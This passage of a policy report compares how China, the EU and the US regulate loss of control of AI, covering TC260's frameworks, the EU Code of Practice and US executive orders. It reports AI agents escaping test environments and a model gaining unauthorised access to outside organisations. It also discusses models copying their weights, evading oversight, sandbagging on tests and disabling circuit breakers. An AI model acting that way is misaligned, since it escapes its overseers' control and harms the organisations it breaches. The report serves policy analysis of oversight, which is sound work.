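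Governments could also regulate the running of models. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and found that 15 already have commercial technology behind them. The methods work much better against a careless customer than against a determined state, and none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Logging what people ask also intrudes on their privacy. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment, though a second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

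Stix and colleagues favour limits on an agent's permissions, which avoid the problem of measurement. An electricity regulator could impose such limits without knowing how much computation went into training the agent or how likely it was to misbehave.

### Rules for learning and rules for restricting

Some rules mainly produce information, while others stop people from doing things.

| | Rules that build knowledge | Rules that restrict |
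|---|---|---|
| Examples | Incident reports, registration, required tests | Licences, limits on use, bans on training above a line |
| Main cost | Staff time and exposure of trade secrets | Delayed or abandoned products |
| If the fear was mistaken | A modest expense | Lost benefits, some of them permanent |
| If the fear was justified | Officials may learn of the danger too late | People gain time, provided that rivals also comply |

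In the invented example, tests that settled the experts' dispute within a year, with no harm in the meantime, would be worth up to $1.7 billion, the difference between acting now and waiting. They would be worth nothing if officials would make the same decision whatever the result. This is a good argument for starting with reporting and testing, which cost little and could change what a government does next.

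Supporters of bans think this underestimates the danger of the first failure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used. The treaty would also monitor training from 10²² operations, about a week's work for 16 advanced chips, so that officials could adjust these thresholds as methods improved. The ban would impose enormous costs if the fear were mistaken, and it would need the agreement of countries that are competing to build such models.

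Supporters of a ban disagree on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Their thresholds for outright prohibition range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. One would forbid training at 10²⁵, the level at which the EU only presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories about an inevitable future make governments overlook moderate options. They compared one text each from MIRI, which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development freed from restrictions; and the research institute DAIR, which concentrates on present harms. In their reading, fear of extinction leads people to call for central control, enthusiasm for growth leads them to reject regulation, and some critics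 of present harms come to see reform as futile. They recommend a more pragmatic approach. Their comparison can show how these arguments work, but not how much the arguments have influenced any law.

Governments can also combine the two kinds of rule. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Commission expects its AI Office to begin with informal cooperation while a model is still in training. Formal requests for information and evaluations can follow, and the Commission can ultimately have a model recalled.

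## China turns Party guidance into technical standards

China has no general AI law. Its officials have instead addressed the fear of losing control in expert guidance, which they have revised every September since 2024, and they are turning parts of it into technical standards. A standard is voluntary unless a law or regulator requires it. So far, China's binding AI rules deal mainly with what AI systems tell people and much less with whether anyone can stop those systems.

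### From a leader's speech to a rule

In outline, a worry passes through four stages on its way to becoming a binding rule, though many worries never reach the last.

| Stage | Who acts | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political direction | Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership | A 2025 call for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response | None, but officials are expected to follow it |
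| Expert framework | TC260, with the internet regulator guiding it | The AI Safety Governance Framework | None |
| Technical standards | TC260 and the national standards authorities | Labels on AI-generated content | Only where a law or regulator requires them |
| Rules | The internet regulator, often with other ministries | The 2023 rules on generative AI | Binding |

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is involved at every stage after the first. It oversees both TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT. CNCERT usually handles cyberattacks, but it organised the drafting of the framework's second version, which was published as a TC260 technical document, according to the official notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba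 and Huawei among the contributors. For the third version, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two other bodies, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. Involving companies gives the regulator technical knowledge it would otherwise lack, and lets the companies influence demands they may later have to meet.

A leader's words can reach these documents quickly. On 17 July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments needed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also posed four questions for the age, starting with "How to get along with thinking machines?" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). Two months later, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, TC260 sets out to answer four "questions of the times" and adopts Xi's heading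 on risk as a guiding principle. The first sentence of the preface lists the same technologies, in the same order, as a sentence in his speech.

TC260's experts seem to influence the leadership's ideas as well as put its instructions into technical language. In 2024, TC260 described AI seizing control from humans, almost two years before Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks also resembles TC260's own categories from 2025.

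### Three versions in three years

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How control might be lost | AI gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | The preface warns of AI that speeds up its own improvement |
| Preventing loss of control as a principle | No | Yes | Yes |
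| Main addition on control | Emergency measures in key sectors | Human final authority, circuit breakers and one-click control | An appendix on managing the risks of agents |
| Grading | Proposed, without a method | Three factors and five levels of risk | An appendix on grading |

The second version contains much the same scenario as the first, but now says that nobody can exclude "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" (translation quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). If AI improves gradually, officials can tighten controls as they go. They can't do that after a leap, so the controls have to be in place beforehand.

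TC260 accordingly added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer report that an appendix on trustworthy AI starts with human control and calls for a system to ensure that "humans retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. TC260 suggests circuit breakers and one-click control for "extreme situations". Judging by the names, a circuit breaker would halt a system when it crosses some limit, and one-click control would let an operator halt it at once.

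Such switches are useful while a developer runs the system on its own machines, but they would do little about copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. They also work only if the system cannot disable them, and the ability to disable them is what would make a system dangerous.

The second version also grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. The levels run from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards. A model would presumably rank low if one restaurant used it to write menus, and much higher if a province used it to run the electricity grid. TC260 leaves each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme.

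This differs from the EU's compute threshold, which can attach duties to a model before anyone uses it. Grading by use makes sense for most harms, because an error does more damage in a power grid than on a menu. It is less suited to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. That model has no users or application yet, so only its intelligence would count towards its grade. The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), included an idea closer to the EU's. It proposed registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold, but gave no number.

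The third version describes the danger in terms Western researchers would recognise. TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement go beyond what they can foresee and control. Anthropic had made a similar argument three months earlier. Unlike the 2024 scenario, this warning does not depend on AI becoming self-aware.

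None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that companies don't have to follow the third version, but regulators can measure them against it. In the interview, reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen added that following it could win customers' trust. Companies that need their regulator's goodwill may still feel pressure to comply.

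### What became of the guidance

The Chinese system can move fast, as it did on labelling AI-generated content. In September 2024 TC260 called for standards on both visible and hidden labels. The following January it published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out the framework. By October 2025 some labelling standards were final and in force. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from America's standards institute, NIST, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

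The warning about AI seizing control appeared in the same 2024 document, but it has led mainly to more guidance. The grading scheme is closer to becoming a formal standard. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft one.

China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). In May, TC260 issued a guide to the ethics and safety of AI applications, and the national standards authorities approved eight technical documents on how agents connect with one another. *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list from the law firm Han Kun Law Offices, describes the eight documents as guidance. The total is a poor measure of efforts to prevent loss of control, since a standard for connecting agents may help companies sell them more than it helps anyone stop them.

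### The guidelines on agents

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines that are the most detailed official text on controlling agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a translation. The guidelines sort decisions into those the agent may make alone, those that need the user's permission, and those only the user may make. A travel company's agent, for example, might compare hotels by itself, ask before paying for one, and never decide whether to hand over a passport number. Under the guidelines, the user should be able to know what the agent decides and should keep the final say, and the agent should not exceed what the user has authorised.

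The agencies also want a tiered system. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator would decide where people may use agents, and could require filings, tests and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies would rely more on companies' self-assessments, on platforms and on industry rules. This resembles the limits on permissions that Stix and colleagues recommend.

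The guidelines demand less than some reporting suggests. The Straits Times reported that they "require developers" to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, but the translated passage calls for the development of tools that would make this possible. It sets no test, deadline or penalty. Much of the rest calls on agencies and companies to "explore", "study" or "encourage". The tiers could still have real force, because the guidelines tie filing, testing and recalls to existing laws and standards.

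The agencies count loss of control among the dangers, but they seem to mean fairly ordinary failures, which would include an agent deleting the wrong files. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists "behavioral loss-of-control" after privacy leaks and unauthorised actions, as a risk that comes with an agent's independence and wide permissions.

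The guidelines are also meant to encourage the use of agents. The regulator presents them as a way to carry out the "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. The guidelines list 19 typical uses, from scientific research to public services, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The lawyer Wang Xinrui thinks the guidelines are mainly for governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and big platforms, which need rules before they can run trials.

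### What companies already have to do

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, before any version of the framework existed, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Other rules cover recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies added rules for AI companions, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime* reports that lawmakers also amended the Cybersecurity Law to support AI and widen enforcement, effective January 2026.

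TC260's security requirements for generative AI indicate how providers prepare for registration. Under the 2024 version, a provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and checks a sample of the model's answers. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A second bank contains questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those sampled. Many of the questions concern politics.

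To guard against loss of control, a government would need to know which models exist, have them tested before release, and be able to take them off the market. China has built the systems to do all three in order to control speech. Officials could in principle add tasks to the question banks that test for loss of control, such as whether a model copies itself to another machine when given the chance.

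This system has two gaps, however. The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research and development that never reaches the public. They would therefore not cover a model that escaped from a laboratory before its release. OpenAI's research model was at about that stage when it gained limited internet access in 2026.

The other gap is in the tests. A regulator can check whether a model repeats a forbidden slogan by reading its answer, but checking whether an agent will evade control requires watching it through a long task, and it may behave well because it has recognised the test. Chinese officials are fairly open about the difficulty. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September that there was still no regular specialist testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data or hidden backdoors in open-source components, according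 to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another official described combining companies' self-assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. In January CAICT, a state think tank, had called AI safety defences still exploratory and said that testing was getting harder, in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

Using the same controls for safety and censorship also makes the two purposes hard to tell apart. Under the agent guidelines, agents should respect "mainstream societal values" and tools should block "non-compliant" behaviour. A tool that stops an agent from emptying a bank account could also stop it from sending a banned article to a friend, and a company that installed it would meet both demands.

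### The law that keeps being promised

China's cabinet, the State Council, announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law. Its legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster progress on laws for the healthy development of AI and on shared elements such as data, algorithms and computing power, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of Chinese policy news. The state planning agency held a press conference on 3 November 2026, and the next day the Chinese business magazine Caixin ran an article headlined *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China will speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation"). China still had no national law devoted to AI, according to the article.

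Two days later, the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified the agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization, People's Daily reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Delay may not reflect a lack of interest, because AI products change quickly and, as Wang Xinrui argues, narrow laws can deal with typical risks in the meantime. This approach has worked for labels on AI-generated content and may work for AI companions. It is harder to see which narrow law would cover a model that nobody can stop, because that problem could arise in any product or before a product exists.

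### Does Beijing mean it?

Some foreign readers suspect that the talk of control is aimed at them, which would make the framework mostly diplomacy and a poor guide to what Chinese companies will have to do. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for readers in China, but they acknowledge some evidence for the other view. TC260 wrote the first version to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and called for countries to share information about threats. However, the framework has already led to domestic standards. The third version could support either view, since it is bilingual but TC260 again released it at China's Cybersecurity Week.

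The official English text of Xi's July speech is a small piece of evidence that the talk of control is not just for foreigners. In *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that Xi used the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, and she thinks it was his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. The passage on risk in the official English text includes the phrase "always under human control" but does not separately mention losing control. If Xi had included the term mainly to impress foreigners, his translators would probably have kept it.

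It is less clear what Xi meant. Arcesati says it is not obvious that China's leaders are worried about alignment as Western researchers understand it. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas leaders used to leave it to the end of their remarks. She connects the change to Chinese models getting close to the frontier. She thinks Beijing now recognises that it cannot credibly lead on AI without engaging with concerns that other countries share, so on her account foreigners are part of the audience after all. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

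Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk, and the third version of the framework supports this. In it, TC260 gives development and security equal emphasis but then calls innovation in AI the first priority. Geopolitechs sums up China's approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way".

China does restrict its AI companies when it considers the reason good enough. About two weeks before the agent guidelines came out, its investment regulators blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. They made this costly decision to protect a strategic industry. China has not yet publicly justified a similarly costly decision by the fear that AI will escape control.

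Open-weight models would be the obvious place for one, but in the same July speech Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, sees a chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while the United States offers few cheap open models. The third version of the framework lists prohibited conduct when downloading and using open models, according to state television, but those limits apply more to a model's users than to its publisher. Media reports in July suggested that China might restrict access to some of its open models, though Arcesati could not tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to keep know-how in China.

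Published safety tests would be another sign of sincerity, but there is little evidence on them. TC260's first framework asked for proper disclosure of AI products' capabilities and risks but set no penalty for failing to disclose them. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, The Straits Times reports, but China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Disclosure is still a weak basis for singling out China. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published safety plans against the assurance expected in other high-risk industries and found a median score of 18 per cent.

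Many Chinese experts think American fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, according to Geopolitechs. They argue that people can always limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. Someone who believes this can sincerely worry about control and still want agents everywhere by 2027, because they expect the limits to hold. The argument is reasonable for an agent that books hotels but less reassuring for the most capable models. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment, the kind of barrier the argument depends on.

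If Schaefer is right, Chinese regulators will soon test models more thoroughly before release and set stricter rules on what companies may publish. Lu says China currently concentrates on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

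## The European Union writes loss of control into law

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that neglects the risk of losing control of its model. The duty to address this risk is based on the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, but the Act's articles on general-purpose models never mention loss of control. The term comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote.

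### From uses to models

When the Commission made its original proposal in April 2021, regulators elsewhere were mostly issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring. This structure had no obvious place for a single model with many uses, such as drafting letters and writing software.

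EU governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its success made the lack of rules for such AI hard to ignore. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November, preferring codes of conduct without penalties, at least at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In December negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that pose systemic risk, with a code of practice to supply the details.

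The Bletchley summit took place about five weeks before that deal. The Act's *Recital 110*, as reproduced on the European Commission's website, refers to risks that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase comes from the Bletchley Declaration, so lawmakers were using a description of the danger that many governments had already accepted. They also listed the risk of models copying themselves or training other models.

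Recitals are not legally binding, but this one became important because the experts who wrote the code used it as a legal basis for their list of risks.

### The duties in the Act

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 51 | A model above the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations presumably poses systemic risk |
| 52 | The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception |
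| 53 | Providers of all general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright law and summarise the training data |
| 54 | Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it |
| 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure |

Critics complain that "systemic risk" is a label for uncertainty about what these models might do and can't be measured. The legal definition supports their complaint, because a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model could therefore drop out of the definition when newer models surpass it, without becoming any safer. Defenders can reply that a fixed list would have become outdated faster,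 since lawmakers in 2023 could hardly have written tests for the agents of 2026. But the lawmakers' choice left most of the detail to the code of practice.

The Commission gave that work to independent chairs, who spent nine months on the safety chapter, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement and chairs the international report, so a researcher who had warned governments also helped write the rules.

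The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March of that year, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version of the chapter has ten. This doesn't necessarily mean the code became weaker, because the chairs may have merged some commitments. They had also ruled out key performance indicators, which would have given regulators common measures of compliance, and tightened the reporting commitments instead.

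### One model under the Code

Suppose a company in Rotterdam has signed the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) and plans to train Heron, a model that will run long software projects on its own.

The company expects Heron to pass the compute threshold, so it notifies the Commission. It must approve a safety framework, a document that explains how it will judge and reduce risks, within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before release. The company can start from a template, such as the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) that METR wrote for an imaginary developer.

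Staff then identify the risks. They must always assess loss of control, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and they add other risks only if they find them. They consider whether Heron could evade oversight, copy itself or automate AI research. They also consider whether it tends to resist changes to its goals or collude with other AI systems, and which tools it can access. Where scientific data are too poor for a full assessment, the Code invokes the precautionary principle, and signatories should take current trends in AI development into account.

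The next step is to write scenarios. In one, Heron is repairing the company's servers when it finds a password and copies its weights to a rented machine. The Code calls for "state-of-the-art" ways of modelling such events but does not name any. Barrett and colleagues propose one from safety engineering. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive, look for commands that could be wrong, late or missing, and ask what might cause each failure. For Heron, this could reveal that the alarm for copied files appears on a dashboard that Heron itself maintains. The method helps less with the hardest cases, since Barrett and colleagues have not yet fully worked it out for groups of agents or for AI that improves itself.

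The company must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It defines measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that Heron has not reached, and describes the safeguards each level requires. At one level, a model might copy itself when somebody supplies the password, and at the next, it might find the password without help. Suppose a model reaches the second level when it succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts, and Heron succeeds in 12 per cent. The Code requires a safety margin for errors in testing and for later improvements. If earlier models became twice as successful once users gave them better tools, the company should treat 12 per cent as 24 and apply the second level's safeguards.

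The company, not the Code, sets the 20 per cent figure and has to justify it, so two developers could accept quite different amounts of risk and both follow the Code.

### Who checks the tests

Heron's testers need time, computing power and access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests. The testers must also reduce the chance that Heron deliberately performs badly.

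The Code partly addresses the conflict of interest in companies evaluating their own models by requiring independent evaluators as well. A company can go without them if its model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test and can ask for more. After release, the company must give outside researchers free access to Heron and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

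The quality of the tests is a more serious problem than who runs them. The Code requires results to be a reasonable guide to how a model behaves outside the test. Uuk and colleagues found no study of loss of control that clearly met this standard, and they warn that this weakness undermines regulators' reliance on current evaluations. Companies may be able to satisfy the Code by documenting how their test differs from the real world, which is useful but doesn't make the result a better guide.

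If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. It must also guard Heron's weights against theft, including by Heron itself. The Code counts AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and spies, and recommends isolated environments to stop models from copying themselves out. These security duties end if the company publishes the weights. The Code does not forbid publication, though it mentions withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard.

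The company then sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The report also covers how the company uses Heron to develop or oversee other models, and its plans for the next six months. The company needs no licence and can release Heron on the day it sends the report. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

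If Heron does copy itself out, the company must file an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

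### The cost to smaller firms

Complying takes staff and money that a small company may not have. The Code allows small and medium-sized firms to write less detailed reports, to put one board member in charge of oversight instead of a committee, and to ask the AI Office for help. The compute threshold exempts most small firms anyway, though it exempts fewer as more models pass it.

One of the Code's shortcuts may help large firms more than newcomers. A company can skip some of the work if its new model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already been through the process, but it needs detailed knowledge of the earlier model. OpenAI or Google can compare a new model with its own previous one, while a newcomer lacks that knowledge of a rival's closed model and would need a well-documented open-weight model instead.

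### Who signed

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. No large Chinese developer was on the first list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers loss of control, and objected in particular to the rules on copyright.

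Meta still has to obey the Act and must show by other means that it complies. The Commission's guidelines warn that companies that have not signed the Code may face more requests for information. Samwald and colleagues write that, even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What the Digital Omnibus delays

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. The part on AI has since changed the Act's timetable, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

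| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
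| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The Omnibus has postponed most of the 2021 plan but not the later addition. As a result, duties concerning a loss-of-control disaster, which nobody has yet seen, now apply before duties concerning biased hiring software, which researchers have documented for years. People who think talk of runaway AI distracts from present harms have good reason to object to this order.

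There is also a practical explanation. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce them. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for market surveillance was. But the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models itself, and the Code was ready.

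The choice is weak evidence that the EU fears losing control of AI, because it spared European employers and manufacturers and kept rules that mainly affect American developers. CERRE wants the EU to combine the Act with competition policy and move gradually towards moderate state control and a more competitive industry.

### The first months of enforcement

Stan reports that the Commission can restrict or recall a model, and can also fine its provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a recall would probably harm the developer more than a fine.

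The AI Office is small for this job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission has recruited Professor Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

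On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The requests followed hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

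The Commission's language soon sharpened. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Xi Jinping had used similar words in July, but Virkkunen was describing a law that her officials were already enforcing.

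The Commission is investigating OpenAI over the intrusion at Hugging Face, and Anthropic because one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Office's questions cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The known actions so far are requests for information.

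Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the intrusion under the Act, so the notice may have arrived too late to be of much use.

### Models the Act may not reach

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A military AI agent could also escape control, and its operators might have more reason to hide the escape. The usual justification for the exemption is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had little choice. The exemption is also narrower than it sounds, because a company that sells a model to the public still has duties under the Act even if an army uses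 the same model.

The exemption for research matters more at present. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment, and lawyers told reporters that this puts the incident outside the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers such escapes. If it doesn't, European law, like China's rules on generative AI, leaves out the stage when developers know least about how a new model behaves.

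Some arguments support the Commission's position. Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind rather than escapes. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, which suggests that it did not want to rely on the exclusion, although a cautious company might report an incident without accepting that it had to.

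OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code, which covers a model's whole life, including its development. Breaching the Code may not be enough for a penalty, because the Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching the voluntary Code. If the Commission does fine a company over an escape during testing, the company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which would have to decide how far the research exemption goes.

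## The United States relies on a voluntary accord and state laws

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies under investigation in Brussels, are American, but no U.S. federal law requires them to keep control of their models. Although President Trump has promised not to restrict AI, his administration has asked developers to submit new models for review, and in September 2026 he signed an accord on safety controls with six companies. The binding requirements come from state laws, mainly those of California and New York.

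### Two presidents' orders

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department and share the results of its safety tests. The order covered loss of control directly, because its list of dangerous abilities included "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

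President Trump signed his own executive order on 2 June 2026. Mondaq (2026) calls it a notable departure for his administration and attributes it to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. The order invites developers to show the government their most advanced models before release, but they can decline. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about competitiveness, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order disclaims any authority to license models or require approval for them (Alston & Bird, 2026).

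That same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. So although a company may refuse a review, it can't assume the government won't intervene.

Commerce also runs the reviews, which have covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). In September a group of organisations asked the administration to publish the framework behind the reviews so that Congress could use it to write its own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers test for evasion of human control or only for hacking, though the order's origins suggest that hacking was the first concern.

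### Growth and the lead over China

Trump gave his reasons in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the industry to slow down. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that AI needed some regulation but did not specify any, and he suggested that winning would help with the risks, ABC News reported.

His other reason is growth. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that investment in data centres had sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, which would make any president reluctant to interfere.

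The argument for staying ahead of China is strongest when the concern is misuse, since an American lead limits what a hostile government can do with AI. It is much weaker when the concern is a model escaping its developer's control, because building a model first does not make it easier to stop, and hurrying leaves less time to find its faults. Trump could reply that if the United States slowed down alone, a less careful country might build the same model anyway.

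Other Republicans were closer to the researchers' view. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", though he also worried about losing ground to China. He proposed "one big meeting" of the industry's leaders.

### The accord

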